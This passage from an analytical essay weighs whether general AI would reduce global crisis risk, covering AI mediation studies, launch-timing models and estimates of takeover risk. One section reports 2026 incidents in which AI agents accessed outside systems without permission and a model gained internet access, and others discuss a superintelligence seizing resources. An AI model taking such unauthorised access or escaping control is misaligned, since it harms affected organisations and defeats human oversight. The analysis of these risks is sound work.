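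An adviser that both sides trusted could prevent this war by convincing them that the figure is 60 percent. But each country has a reason to hide its weaknesses from the adviser. Fearon also described wars that happen because a country can't commit itself to keeping a promise. If A will be much stronger in ten years and could then break a deal, B may prefer to fight now, and an accurate forecast would only confirm B's fears.

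The best evidence on AI as a mediator comes from ordinary political disagreements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a group of about five privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system chooses which drafts to show by applying a voting rule to the predicted rankings. The members vote and write criticisms, which the system uses to revise the winning statement.

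Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were not professionals, though they could earn a bonus for winning. After the criticisms, the machine's statements gave minority opinions 36 percent of the weight, somewhat more than the minorities' average share of the group, which was 29 percent.

Groups also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group of five split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. Agreement didn't change when people only read one another's opinions. It seemed to rise after rounds that a human mediator won,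 so the mediation itself may matter more than who does it.

In a representative sample of 200 British people, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, including asylum and prisons. Opinion on Brexit didn't move at all, and disputes in a global crisis are often at least as entrenched.

Later work on small disputes is encouraging. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) found that AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than novice human mediators did. The AI mediators also suggested more trades in which each side gives up something it values less. The evidence that this led to better deals for both sides was only marginally significant.

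Amdahl's law also limits how much AI can speed up mediation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator but leaves participants with as much to read and write as before. If a discussion takes 20 minutes and a human mediator needs 5, an instant mediator would make it only 1.33 times faster. AI's larger advantage is scale, since a system could combine the opinions of thousands of people if they were willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI would run, especially if they already distrusted AI.

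There is also a dispute about whether agreement is the right target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. In an epidemic, a statement that everyone can accept may also be too vague to act on. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement as well as agreement. They also warn that the machine doesn't check facts, so a badly informed group may get a badly informed statement.

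Results from British volunteers are weak evidence about governments. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* calls the use of AI in negotiations between countries speculative. The Habermas Machine relies on people stating their views sincerely. The volunteers had little to gain by lying, but a diplomat who knows how the system works could exaggerate a demand to shift the group statement in their favour.

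Agreeing on a statement is also easier than keeping a promise. All ten countries in the climate example could sincerely endorse "we should all cut emissions", and each would still be $7 billion better off if it didn't cut its own. An AI mediator would need to help them agree on penalties and inspections as well.

Games between AI models provide a little evidence on conflict. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports that letting the models communicate reduced conflict to 42.5 percent of games. But the models were playing the countries, so this is weak evidence of how a mediator would affect real governments. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the models could announce their intentions every turn but never made a concession.

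### Where knowledge, agreement or execution is scarce

How much better analysis would help depends on what a crisis response is short of. The table gives a rough classification.

| Situation | Scarcest thing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First weeks of a new virus | Knowledge | Nobody knows how fast it spreads or whom it kills |
| Producing a vaccine that has been designed | Execution | Trials and factories take months |
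| Restrictions in a long epidemic | Agreement | People weigh deaths, schooling and income differently |
| Climate change | Agreement | Each country gains by leaving the cost to others |
| Asteroid on course for Earth | Knowledge, then execution | Astronomers have to find it before engineers can deflect it |
| Nuclear confrontation | Agreement | Neither side can trust the other's promises |
| Famine in a war zone | Execution | Armed groups block the food |

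Premise 4 is most convincing for the first weeks of a new virus and least convincing for a famine like Somalia's. Even with a new virus, some of the missing knowledge has to come from testing patients, and a general system would help mainly by deciding whom to test and by drawing conclusions sooner.

These shortages are connected, so a system that relieves one may relieve another. For example, learning how to make clean energy cheaper makes agreement less necessary. But better knowledge can also make agreement harder. Before an epidemic, few people know whether they will lose more from the disease or from the restrictions. Once shopkeepers learn from a good forecast that they will go bankrupt, and pensioners learn that they are in danger, each group has a stronger reason to insist on its own plan.

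Governments could therefore try to decide before a crisis how to weigh lost schooling against deaths, who gets the first vaccines, and how to compensate businesses that have to close. An AI mediator would be more useful then, because thousands of people would have months to write down their views and criticise the result.

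## Whether general AI would remove more danger than it adds

Even if a general system improved the response to every crisis, building it could be dangerous enough to outweigh that benefit. Premise 5 is that a general system would remove more danger than it adds, and that no safer route would do as well.

### Background risk and transition risk

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), by Stephen McAleese, compares background risk with transition risk, which Bostrom called state risk and step risk when he drew the distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Each year that countries keep nuclear weapons, for example, adds a little to the total chance of nuclear war, whereas people face the danger of launching the first superintelligence only once, however long they prepare.

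In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the main risks of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

| Cause | Chance per century |
|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
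| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers created by people | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers created by people | 1 in 50 |
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |

The first five dangers add up to a risk of only about 0.003 percent a year. McAleese guesses that an extra year of safety research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, roughly 300 times as much. If those five were the only other dangers, people could wait a very long time before building superintelligence.

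McAleese thinks the best argument for developing superintelligence quickly comes from the next three rows, which mostly concern technologies that people are still developing. Together, these rows add up to a risk of about 8 percent a century. A superintelligence that arrived first might protect people from these technologies, as Bostrom argued about nanotechnology in 2003, but there would also be less time to make it safe. McAleese would prefer to slow down all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, though he admits that this would take a lot of coordination.

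The risks in the table other than AI add up to about 0.09 percent a year if spread evenly over the century. These estimates are one philosopher's judgments, and they leave out disasters such as COVID-19, which killed millions of people without threatening humanity's survival.

### When to launch

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom describes as minimalist, weighs the two kinds of risk against each other. Let h be the background risk per year and P the chance that a launch kills everyone. Safety research lowers P by a fraction r of its current value each year. If the launch succeeds, the system removes all background risk. The chance of surviving both the wait and a launch at time t is then

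S(t) = e^(−ht) × (1 − P(t))

Waiting slightly longer reduces the first factor at a rate of h a year, because something else may go wrong in the meantime. It increases the second factor at a rate of rP/(1 − P), because the launch becomes safer. People should therefore wait as long as the gain exceeds the loss, and launch when

rP/(1 − P) = h

or, rearranged, when P has fallen to h/(r + h).

Suppose the risk from launching general AI, P, starts at 10 percent and falls at a rate, r, of 5 percent a year, while the background risk, h, is 0.1 percent a year. The best time to launch is when P reaches h ÷ (r + h), or about 2 percent, which takes about 33 years. If narrow AI halved the background risk, for example by catching outbreaks early, the best wait would grow to about 46 years and the risk at launch would fall to about 1 percent.

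These inputs are illustrative, and r is the hardest to estimate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. The table varies only r.

| Yearly fall in AI risk (r) | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 10% |
| 1% | 10 years | 9% |
| 5% | 33 years | 2% |
| 10% | 23 years | 1% |
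| 50% | 8 years | 0.2% |

The wait is longest when safety research is moderately productive. Very productive research soon makes the system safe enough to launch, while very unproductive research adds less safety each year than the background risk takes away. So by this rule, someone who thinks safety research is nearly useless has a reason to launch a fairly safe system at once.

Whether a safer route would do as well depends on how far ahead people look. The next table returns to the original inputs.

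| Plan | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 90% | 90% |
| Never launch | 90% | 37% |
| Wait 33 years, then launch | 95% | 95% |
| Halve background risk and never launch | 95% | 61% |
| Halve background risk, wait 46 years, then launch | 97% | 97% |

Over a century, using narrow AI to halve the background risk is as good as a well-timed launch of general AI. Over a thousand years it is much worse, because even a small yearly risk accumulates unless people keep finding ways to reduce it. Doing both is best over either period. On these figures, premise 5 supports building general AI eventually but gives no reason to hurry.

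Under this rule, a government's interests can also conflict with everyone else's. A government that feared an enemy might put the yearly risk of its own destruction at 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. With r at 5 percent, it would accept any AI risk below about 17 percent. It would therefore launch at once, even though humanity would do better to wait 33 years.

### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

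Bostrom reaches a much more impatient conclusion in 2026 because he counts every death and not only extinction. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everybody, it raises life expectancy as long as

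(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If m₀ is the yearly chance of death before the launch and m₁ the chance after a successful one, the condition becomes

x < 1 − m₁/m₀

The highest acceptable risk equals the share of yearly deaths that the system would prevent. Ending ageing would prevent nearly all of them. The last two rows below apply the same formula to a system that removes the risk of global catastrophe but does nothing about ageing or ordinary disease.

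| What the system achieves | Life expectancy | Highest acceptable AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ends ageing | 1,400 years | 97% |
| Adds 20 years of life | 60 years | 33% |
| Removes a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe | 41.7 years | 4% |
| Removes a 0.003% yearly risk of catastrophe | 40.05 years | 0.1% |

The 97 percent figure therefore rests almost entirely on medicine. For global crises alone, the calculation justifies a risk of at most about 4 percent, and only if the system removes the whole danger. Most estimates of AI risk by researchers and company heads are higher.

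Bostrom accepts that specialised AI or ordinary research could produce an anti-ageing treatment before general AI does, and that this could postpone the best launch date considerably. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, since most of them would live to see it.

Bostrom's paper also includes a timing model. In it, the best wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50 percent. With the inputs that gave 33 years above, his formula gives no wait, because his model assumes that about 2.5 percent of people die each year, while the earlier calculation assumes a background risk of only 0.1 percent a year.

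Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. When he allows for this kind of caution, the waits get longer, but not dramatically. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that this captures what people want. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. That is his guess, not a survey result, but it is easy to believe.

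Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom does discuss how people's interests differ. He argues that those who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose. A vote might therefore be closer than Häggström expects, but nobody has proposed holding one. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

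### Counting future generations

The 97 percent figure also depends on leaving out people not yet born. Bostrom left an analysis that includes them for later work, which he says "might never get done". In a 2003 paper, he had argued that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

Suppose humanity could last a million years if it survives the next few decades. A ten-year delay would take up 0.001 percent of that time. If r, the yearly rate at which AI risk falls, is 5 percent, the delay would reduce that risk from 10 percent to about 6 percent. After subtracting the background risk, the chance of a long future rises from 90 to 93 percent.

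But about 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 620 million would die during the delay, and an early success might have saved many of them. Someone who cares only about people now alive could reasonably want to launch at once, while someone who gives future generations equal weight would wait, and no forecast can show which of them is right.

Concern for future generations does not justify giving up general AI permanently. Unless something removed it, a background risk of 0.1 percent a year would leave humanity little chance of lasting 10,000 years. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many people who put the far future first regard AI as the century's leading threat to it. Poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more important if the arguments for that threat are weak.

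### Whether general intelligence is itself the danger

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, disagrees with these calculations' assumption that a successful launch ends the danger. He argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of its own species, and calls this the existential risk paradox. The reasoning that produced modern physics also produced nuclear weapons. He expects even an AGI with good goals to have the same problem, because it could change the world in ways that nobody, including the system itself, could fully predict.

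Much of Klotz's evidence comes from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, while *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old. But this compares one species with whole groups of species, and today's four species of horseshoe crab are far younger than 450 million years. The comparison also suffers from survivorship bias, as Klotz concedes. More than 99 percent of all species that ever lived are extinct, and nearly all of them lacked general intelligence.

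Klotz finds that small bodies, varied diets and burrowing helped animals survive mass extinctions, but intelligence did not. However, no species alive during those extinctions had general intelligence, so the extinctions provide no evidence on whether it helps. He also cites a study in which mammals with larger brains were at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters, neither of which applies to software.

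General intelligence may be unusually dangerous, but unintelligent life can endanger itself too. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria released large amounts of oxygen into the air. This probably poisoned many other microbes, and many geologists think it helped cause a severe ice age.

Ord's estimates are better evidence for Klotz's view than the horseshoe crabs are. He estimates that the existential risks people have created, including AI, total more than 17 percent a century, compared with 0.01 percent for asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes. If those figures are even roughly right, human intelligence has so far added far more existential risk than it has removed.

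Klotz takes most seriously the objection that intelligence can also prevent extinction. He replies that no species has yet used it to do so, and that people seem to create extinction risks faster than they learn to control them. People have made some progress on control. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit, although asteroids were never a large part of the total risk.

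His claim about well-aligned AI matters most for premise 5, and we can use the launch model to estimate how much. Suppose a successful system leaves a yearly risk of k, including any new dangers it creates. If the transition risk is 2 percent, the chance of surviving the next century is 0.98 × e^(−100k), compared with about 90.5 percent without a launch. Launching is better if k is below about 0.08 percent, so the system needs to reduce the background risk by only about a fifth. If the transition risk is 10 percent, launching is slightly worse even if the system leaves no yearly risk.

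Klotz thinks k could be higher than the present background risk, but gives no estimate. His argument from evolution doesn't establish this, but the dual-use argument makes it a real possibility, especially if many people have obedient systems and some of those people want to do harm.

### How large the transition risk is

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the transition risk near certainty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies train AI systems instead of designing them in detail, so a superintelligence would have goals that nobody chose. In their view, it would take the resources people need to live, and its makers would get no second attempt. Bostrom reports that they want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

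Other estimates are lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites estimates of 20 percent from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10 to 25 percent from Amodei. It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which studies when countries would gain by pausing, uses 15 percent but warns that the surveys behind it are very uncertain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose figures Gan uses, gives a worked example with a 75 percent chance of losing control if development runs at full speed.

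If r is 5 percent and h is 0.1 percent, a starting risk of 15 percent means waiting about 41 years, 75 percent means about 73 years, and 99 percent means about 78 years. Disagreement about P changes the wait less than one might expect, because in this model a steady rate of progress eventually brings down any starting risk. But people who think disaster is nearly certain usually also think progress is slow, and starting from 99 percent with r at 0.5 percent means waiting about 356 years.

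*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives economic reasons for a lower P. Thompson argues that even a superintelligence with bad goals might leave people alive, much as a dictator who expects to stay in power has a reason not to ruin the taxpayers. If several systems competed, people could flee to the one that took the least from them. The argument holds only while people produce something useful to the system that it can't get more cheaply from machines. Thompson also finds that people become steadily worse off across his three cases, so survival alone wouldn't make the launch a success.

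### What the 2026 incidents show about P

Until recently, almost all the evidence about P was theoretical. In 2026, AI agents repeatedly accessed outside systems without permission. OpenAI began reviewing its models' activity after an incident in July, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

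OpenAI paused training twice. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

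These incidents should raise most people's estimate of P, but probably not by much. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to be hard to control, in which case P is 30 percent, or fairly easy to control, in which case P is 2 percent. Their overall estimate is 16 percent. If such incidents are twice as likely when AI is hard to control, the chance that it is hard to control rises from a half to two-thirds, and the overall estimate rises to about 21 percent.

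A defender of general AI can fairly point out that the company noticed the problems, stopped and made repairs, and that none of the incidents came close to a global catastrophe. But other incidents may have gone undetected. The Straits Times also reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. The company said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

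The pauses show that a leading company can stop briefly, even while competing with others. If ordinary safety research reduces risk by 5 percent a year, though, 11 days of it would lower a 10 percent risk only to about 9.985 percent. Repairing a known weakness may reduce risk faster than that average rate, but the waits in the launch model last years.

### The dangers of narrow systems

Avoiding general AI would not remove the danger from AI. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a system with expertise in biology or hacking could help someone cause a disaster even if it were mediocre at everything else. The article accepts that losing control of AI altogether is a danger specific to AGI.

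Bostrom similarly worries that, in the period just before AGI, specialised systems could spread the ability to make biological weapons, enable swarms of armed drones or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a war. If narrow AI doubled the background risk to 0.2 percent a year instead of halving it, the best wait would fall from 33 years to about 19, and people would have to launch AGI at a risk of nearly 4 percent.

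Proposals for specialised systems with a coordinator therefore need controls on who can use the dangerous ones. But this is a weak argument for general AI, because a general system that knows biology and programming can help with the same kinds of harm. Developers could also build the narrow systems that detect outbreaks or test vaccines without building the riskiest ones.

### What a delay can cost

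A delay may add danger. Gan observes that AI systems already in use carry a background risk. Slower development means longer exposure to this risk, while the danger of each step to a stronger system stays the same. A pause helps only if people use the time to learn how to make the next system safer.

In Gan's numerical example, the most advanced system would be about 57 times as dangerous as his proposed limit of roughly 1 percent a month allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months with all of a company's computers working on it. A company that did safety research first and then resumed development could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, and its customers would lose 13 percent of the value of its services over five years. But the example takes its inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and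 its result holds only if safety research is productive enough.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or into military programmes. Computers would keep improving, so progress could be dangerously sudden when the pause ended. If people paused too early and nothing happened, they might refuse to pause again when it mattered. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is, and several depend on how governments design the pause.

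He would rather move quickly until a system is ready and then pause before fully deploying it, usually for a few months to a few years. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. That is a good reason to save some of the waiting for the end, but a rival may be close behind by then. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, so a pause of more than a few months might need the rival's agreement.
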